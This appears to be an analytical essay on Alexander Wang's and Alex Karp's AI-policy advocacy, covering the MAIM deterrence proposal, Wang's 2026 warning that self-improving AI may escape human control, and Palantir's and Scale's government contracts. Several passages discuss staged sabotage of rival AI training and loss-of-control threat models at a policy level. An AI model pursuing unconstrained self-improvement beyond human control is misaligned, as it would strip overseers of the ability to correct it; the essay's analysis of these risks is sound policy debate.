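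The sabotage would come in stages. A country would first use spies to find out what its rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then quietly spoil the model's training. If that was not enough, the country could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb them. Wang and his co-authors think data centres are so vulnerable that this threat already exists. To keep it from starting a war by accident, they want governments to explain in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and eventually accept inspections.

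MAIM adds the punishment missing from the prisoner's dilemma between America and China. In the earlier numbers, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and being the only one to build is worth 4. Suppose a rival sabotages the attempt with probability q, and a sabotaged attempt is worth −2 because the builder loses data centres and risks war. Trying to build is then worth 4(1 − q) − 2q, or 4 − 6q, on average. That is less than 3 whenever q is more than one in six, so a threat of sabotage can work even if it will probably not be carried out.

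This is also why the three men oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended in November 2024. Satellites could see the huge data centres it would need, and China would be unlikely to wait for America to finish. The objection applies only partly to Karp's new Manhattan Project, which is for AI weapons in general, because a drone that chooses its own targets is dangerous to China but does not threaten to end its independence all at once.

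The paper and the "AI war" letter are compatible as policy. Wang doesn't propose a secret dash to superintelligence in the letter, and the paper also recommends that America compete, including by making more AI chips at home. Their language is harder to reconcile. A month after warning that a bid for dominance invites sabotage, Wang told Congress to "Dominate" and quoted with approval Trump's policy of "global AI dominance." The winner-take-all argument deepens the conflict, because if a modest lead in ordinary AI could become permanent, China would have a reason to sabotage ordinary American data centres, and MAIM would no longer protect anything short of superintelligence.

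Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, raised the most practical objection to MAIM in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Missile silos and nuclear tests are fairly easy to detect, but nobody can see from outside how close a model is to superintelligence. A country might act too late, or attack a harmless project. Wang and his co-authors rely on spies to solve this at first, and on inspections later. AI companies leak information, so spies would probably learn what a rival was attempting, but they might not learn how soon it would succeed, which even the engineers may not know.

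AI companies are now fairly open about pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training," and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." If every leading company says it is working on this, a government that wants to sabotage only the dangerous projects will struggle to choose which ones to target.

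### The warning of November 2026

Wang returned to self-improvement on November 22, 2026, in an essay on X titled "Superintelligence is Arriving." Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, verified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Wang wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison, Lichtenberg reported.

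In the essay, Wang reasoned that AI research demands much less intellect than solving the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be able to automate all of it and become superhuman at improving themselves. They would also speed up weapons research. He pointed to two years of progress in coding, cyber capabilities and AI agents, according to The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026). In his view, practical knowledge, "plumbing" and experimentation still hold AI back.

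Those could hold it back for some time. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a model working on one gets quick feedback on its mistakes. An AI researcher often has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes chips, electricity and weeks. Similarly, most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories for uranium and plutonium, and more brilliant physicists would not have built them much faster. AI research doesn't need such factories, though, and its experiments run on machines that the companies already own.

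Wang found it hard to imagine that people could keep control of "fully unconstrained" self-improvement, or of AI a thousand times more capable than they are. But Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that he accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable. He wanted AI companies to leave their "default path" and build technology that gives people more power over their own lives.

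Many readers responded by asking why he was building it. Jon Favreau, once Barack Obama's chief speechwriter, used an expletive in calling the post madness and said elected officials should stop the companies from handing control to machines. Megyn Kelly, a conservative commentator, wanted an "all-hands-on-deck reaction." Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang had asked Congress in 2025 for light, uniform rules, but critics were now using his warning to argue for much heavier ones.

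He replied that "this path is not inevitable" and cited Meta as an example. The company had delayed its Muse model for months, and Zuckerberg had called on every AI company to use the vast majority of its compute for serving people and customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. Meta presumably gave something up by delaying the model. The promise about compute is weaker evidence, because serving customers is Meta's business anyway and a small share of its compute is still a lot. A tenth of Meta's capital spending in 2026 would be about $14 billion.

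Zuckerberg's plan also fits badly with *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper Wang signed in 2025. In an essay in August, Zuckerberg wrote that the best path was "delivering superintelligence to everyone." The paper has a long section on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which would be difficult if everyone had superintelligence.

The passages that Lichtenberg, Giella and The New Indian Express quote from Wang's essay don't mention China, yet China is the obvious difficulty with his advice. In 2025 he told Congress that America must "not only match but exceed" the Chinese Communist Party's intensity on AI. If an American company now leaves the default path and Chinese companies stay on it, the Chinese companies may reach superintelligence first.

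There were some signs that China might be willing to talk. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. On November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But these are only words. According to jacquesthibs' account, China's record of the meeting adds little detail, and the journal did not call for slowing down. Guardrails would also need tests that both countries trust, and Wang had asked Congress in his testimony to keep China out of the international network of government institutes that could develop such tests.

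## Government contracts and the charge of self-interest

Critics of Karp and Wang think that warnings about China are good for business. In their account, an executive warns of a threat, the government spends more to meet it, and his company wins some of the contracts. The money and contacts then give him more say in policy. Hartung (2025), who studies the arms industry, makes this charge in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren’t Just Greedy—They’re Bloodthirsty* about the new Manhattan Project that Karp wants for AI weapons. He predicts that Karp's approach "will yield billions of taxpayer dollars for Palantir" and similar companies.

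Palantir now earns billions from the government, even without a Manhattan Project for AI. It is harder to say how much Karp's warnings contributed to that.

### Palantir's contracts

In July 2025 the U.S. Army (2025) merged 75 contracts for Palantir's software into one agreement that lets the Army and other parts of the Pentagon buy up to $10 billion of software within ten years. By May 2026 the government had committed $414.1 million, about 4% of the maximum, according to Federal Compass, a service that tracks federal contracts.

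The Maven contract has a ceiling of $1.275 billion, up from $480 million when the Pentagon signed it in May 2024. HigherGov, a tracking service, listed about $329 million in commitments by June 2026.

A single programme can be reported at several different values. Vantage is the Army's system for analysing data on troop readiness, recruiting and supplies. Its 2024 contract had a ceiling of $618.9 million and a stated value of $400.7 million over up to four years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024). A year later the Army placed a one-year order for Vantage under the new $10 billion agreement and committed $68.9 million, according to HigherGov.

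Among the smaller contracts, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril share $192 million in orders for eight of the Army's TITAN intelligence vehicles, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. A race with China does not justify another of Palantir's contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that the company won $30 million in April 2025 for ImmigrationOS, which gives the government near real-time data on people who are self-deporting.

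Revenue is a better guide to Palantir's financial interest than any contract ceiling. Gerut (2026) reports in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* that the company earned $953 million from the US government in the third quarter of 2026, about 41% of its total revenue. That is more than the government had committed by June under the Army agreement and the Maven contract combined. The rest presumably came from other agencies, older contracts and secret work.

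The government's share of revenue was about the same as a year earlier, because government revenue and total revenue both grew by 96%. But sales to American businesses reached $984 million, overtaking sales to the US government for the first time. American customers, government and commercial, supplied 84% of revenue, a Palantir executive told investors in 6ix's transcript, *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Palantir therefore gains when either American generals or American executives fear falling behind.

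### From warnings to orders

The critics' account holds only if the warnings help cause the spending. The timing fits, since the Army agreement came five months after Karp's book. But Pentagon officials give a different reason for Maven's growth. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026, before the war in Iran began. By September it had more than 100,000 users, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's AI chief said the software had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

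Iran is not a serious competitor in AI, so the war created demand for Palantir's software without an AI race. Officials who bought the software have reason to praise it, and the number of targets does not show how many were chosen correctly or whether the strikes helped win the war. Still, a commander who has used the software and wants more of it probably doesn't need a book to persuade him.

The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven. That exceeds the existing contract's ceiling, so if Congress approves it, the Pentagon will have to raise the ceiling again or buy through another agreement, such as the Army's.

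It is easier to see how contracts lead to influence. In June 2025 the Army Reserve made Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, a lieutenant colonel in a new unit that advises the Army on technology. Michael Kratsios, a former Scale executive, became Trump's science adviser and helped write the administration's AI plan. Kratsios had served in Trump's first administration before he joined Scale, so he did not owe his influence to the company, but Scale still had a very useful connection in the administration.

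Business Operators for National Defense, a programme that began in February 2026, also places selected executives inside the Pentagon's purchasing system to speed up weapons production. According to two sources cited in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026), the programme influenced a one-page order that the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, signed that August. In the order, titled "Funding Palantir," Feinberg told officials to find up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027. He said the services were helping to explain delays in making munitions, but did not name the products. It is unclear whether anyone from Palantir was involved in the order.

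A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that such memos were standard practice and went to many companies, but would not name another company that had received one through the programme.

### Wang's advice and Scale's products

Scale's military business was much smaller. A 2022 agreement let federal agencies buy up to $249 million of its services. In March 2025, the Pentagon's innovation unit gave it the Thunderforge planning contract without publishing the price. After Wang left, Scale won an Army research contract worth about $99 million and an agreement with the Pentagon's AI office worth up to $100 million. Meta's promise to buy at least $500 million of data a year is larger than any of these amounts.

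In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, also chose Scale as its first outside evaluator of AI models. Developers could volunteer to have Scale test their models and share the results with the institute. Three weeks earlier, Wang had asked in his letter to Trump for NIST to develop such tests. The institute and Scale had probably been talking before then, so the letter is unlikely to have led to the appointment. But Wang was recommending a policy that was about to benefit his company.

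The table compares Wang's main recommendations from the letter and his April testimony with what Scale sold.

| Wang's recommendation | Related Scale product | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Spend about 30% of government AI money on data | Data labelling and preparation | Close |
| Make all agencies AI-ready by 2027 | Data preparation | Close |
| Create a National AI Data Reserve | Data preparation | Close |
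| Start an AI agent programme in every agency | AI agents, as in Thunderforge | Close |
| Have NIST develop tests for AI models | Model testing | Close |
| Promote American AI abroad | Software for foreign governments, such as Qatar's | Partial |
| Review regulations that affect AI jobs | None, though Scale relied on gig workers | Weak |
| Replace state AI rules with one federal standard | None, though its customers would save effort | Weak |
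| Spend about 60% of government AI money on compute | None | None |
| Produce the world's cheapest electricity | None | None |

The data recommendation could have been worth a lot to Scale. By Wang's figures, compute and data together received about 10% of the government's AI spending. His proposed split would give data $300 million of every $1 billion, at least $200 million more than before. But compute would gain at least $500 million, and Scale did not sell compute. Scale might have gained indirectly, since its customers would have liked more compute and cheaper electricity, but someone who wanted only to enrich Scale would have proposed a different split.

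Wang closed the letter by writing that Scale "stands ready to be a partner," which reads like a sales pitch. But he had founded the company because he thought the industry was neglecting data, and if he sincerely believed this, his advice would match his products anyway. A recommendation that cost Scale money would help distinguish sincere belief from self-interest. For example, Wang could have suggested that agencies label their own data, or that no company should test the models of developers to which it sells training data, but he suggested neither in the letter.

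### Whether Karp and Wang are biased

Critics often treat three different charges as one: that Karp and Wang are biased, that their claims about China are false, and that following their advice gives too much power to a few companies and officials. Any of these could be true without the others.

The evidence of bias is strong. Both men had large stakes in companies that sold what they recommended, and the errors in Wang's testimony all made China's effort look bigger. In a February 2025 call quoted by Hartung, Karp told investors that whatever was good for the country would be "very good for Palantir." Laleh Khalili, an academic who writes on war and commerce, says in the London Review of Books that Karp's book "effectively serves as a sales brochure for his firm." She points out that Karp's answer to a more assertive China and Russia is to invest in the technologies that Palantir and similar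 companies sell.

Their defenders can reply that both men chose military work when it was unpopular. Scale lost employees over it, and Palantir's Pentagon business had seemed to be fading before Maven. This is good evidence that they believe what they say, but weaker evidence that their judgement is sound, since people can sincerely hold beliefs that make them money. Military work was also more attractive to a small company when Google's engineers were refusing to do it.

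A seller's warning should carry less weight than a neutral expert's, even if the seller is sincere. Suppose a reader thinks the threat from China is equally likely to be serious or exaggerated. Someone who sells military software might warn of the threat 95% of the time if it is serious and 80% of the time if it is exaggerated. That warning should raise the reader's confidence that the threat is serious from 50% to only about 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75). An expert with nothing to sell might give the same warning 90% of the time if the threat is serious and 20% of the time if it is exaggerated, which would raise the reader's confidence to about 82%. These numbers are invented, but whenever a seller is only slightly more likely to warn of a serious threat than an exaggerated one, the warning is still weak evidence that the threat is serious and should not make the reader doubt it.

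The same reasoning applies to the critics. Hartung is a senior research fellow at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, and his byline in Foreign Policy In Focus advertised a forthcoming book on how runaway military spending bankrupts America. His stake is tiny compared with Karp's, but readers could have predicted which side he would take. His arguments need checking as much as Karp's do.

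### Whether the threat is false

Palantir's financial accounts do not show what China is doing, so a critic who wants to show that Karp and Wang are wrong needs evidence about Chinese models, Chinese weapons or the effect of AI on war.

Hartung expects AI weapons to do no better than the "electronic battlefield" of Vietnam, Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield and the precision weapons of the Gulf War. In each case, he argues, the technology disappointed, opponents found cheap ways around it, or morale and local knowledge mattered more. This is a useful warning against Karp's more excited passages. But the Gulf War is an odd example of failure, since the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in six weeks. It could also be bad for the United States if only its opponents had AI weapons, even if those weapons did less than their supporters hoped.

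Hartung is more persuasive against Karp's hope that America and its allies could keep "exclusive control" of AI weapons. He notes that China has the resources and talent to join an AI arms race. This weakens Karp's case for a new Manhattan Project, but it supports his claim that China could build the weapons. Hartung and Karp mostly disagree about what America should do.

### Whether the race concentrates power

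Critics can support the charge about power without proving anyone's motives, but they need evidence that few companies get the work, that other companies could do it, and that the government would find it hard to stop using its current suppliers.

Much evidence suggests that Palantir often faces no competition. The Pentagon awarded the Maven contract after receiving one bid. The Army signed its $10 billion agreement four months after cancelling plans for a different software purchase of the same size, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025). In *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, Wakeman (2026) points out that Feinberg's August memo lacks the justification legally required for buying from a single supplier. Feinberg did much to secure Palantir's position with this memo and an earlier one in March, which ordered the Pentagon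 to make Maven a programme of record, giving it a regular place in the budget.

Hartung had noted a year earlier that Feinberg had a long history of investing in military companies. That history is a reason to want the missing justification in writing, though it is not evidence that Feinberg profits from Palantir's contracts.

The Army has its own reasons for wanting a single agreement. Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* (2025) reported that the Army was spending considerable time and money on dozens of separate purchases of Palantir's software. The Army expects discounts and lower reseller fees on software it had already decided to buy. Axios also quoted praise for the deal from Wendy Anderson, who worked for Palantir after serving as a defense secretary's chief of staff.

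Some figures on Palantir's dominance are less impressive than they sound. Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money the Pentagon spent in fiscal 2025 through a new method for buying commercial technology, but its share was just $27 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026).

The Pentagon also turns the company away at times. In 2016 Palantir successfully sued the Army for planning to build its own intelligence software without properly considering commercial products. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Palantir made a similar complaint about the Defense Intelligence Agency in 2026. *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which hears such complaints, lists a Palantir protest against that agency as dismissed. A dismissal can mean that the complaint failed or that the agency agreed to reconsider.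 Palantir has argued for open competition when it was the outsider, and the same argument applies to contracts it now holds without competition.

The government could find Palantir harder to replace than it was to hire. Khalili describes how military software companies now sell subscriptions instead of programs that the customer owns. The customer pays for as long as it needs the software, and the company can update it or switch it off remotely. More than 100,000 people use Maven, so a future defense secretary who wanted another supplier would have to retrain them and move their data during whatever conflict was under way.

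Karp has warned businesses about much the same danger from other AI companies, and in 2026 he said Palantir had "Marxist overtones." Stanciuc (2026), in *The one-directional radicalism of Alex Karp*, replies that Palantir itself "owns the pipes." A customer that followed Karp's advice to own its data and models could still be unable to work without Palantir's platform. Stanciuc's example is ImmigrationOS, which combines passport records, Social Security files, tax returns and licence-plate readings into a profile that helps an officer decide whom to find next.

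In May 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees raised concerns about this kind of power in an open letter. They accused the company of abandoning its founding principles and helping to normalise authoritarianism under Trump. Their complaint was about what officials could do with Palantir's software at home, and the threat from China would not answer it, even if that threat is as serious as Karp thinks.

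The United States can compete with China in AI without relying on a single supplier. Someone could accept everything Karp and Wang say about China and still want several companies to compete for each contract, software that works with rival products, and courts that limit how officials use that software. Competition would probably also give the armed forces better software.

### Wang's change of message

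Wang changed employers between his "AI war" letter and his warning of November 2026, and his message changed roughly as the critics would predict. Scale could sell data and agents to a government that feared China. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and had struggled to keep up with the best models, so it might well gain if its rivals slowed down.

But AI had also advanced since Wang wrote to Trump, when no system had come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Amodei and other heads of AI companies also called for a slowdown in September 2026, without having changed jobs. Karp saw the same progress, kept his job and continued to warn about being left behind.

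Wang had also raised the danger of losing control of AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, before he had any reason to please Meta. This makes it less likely that his concern began when he changed employers, though his new job may have made it easier to discuss publicly.
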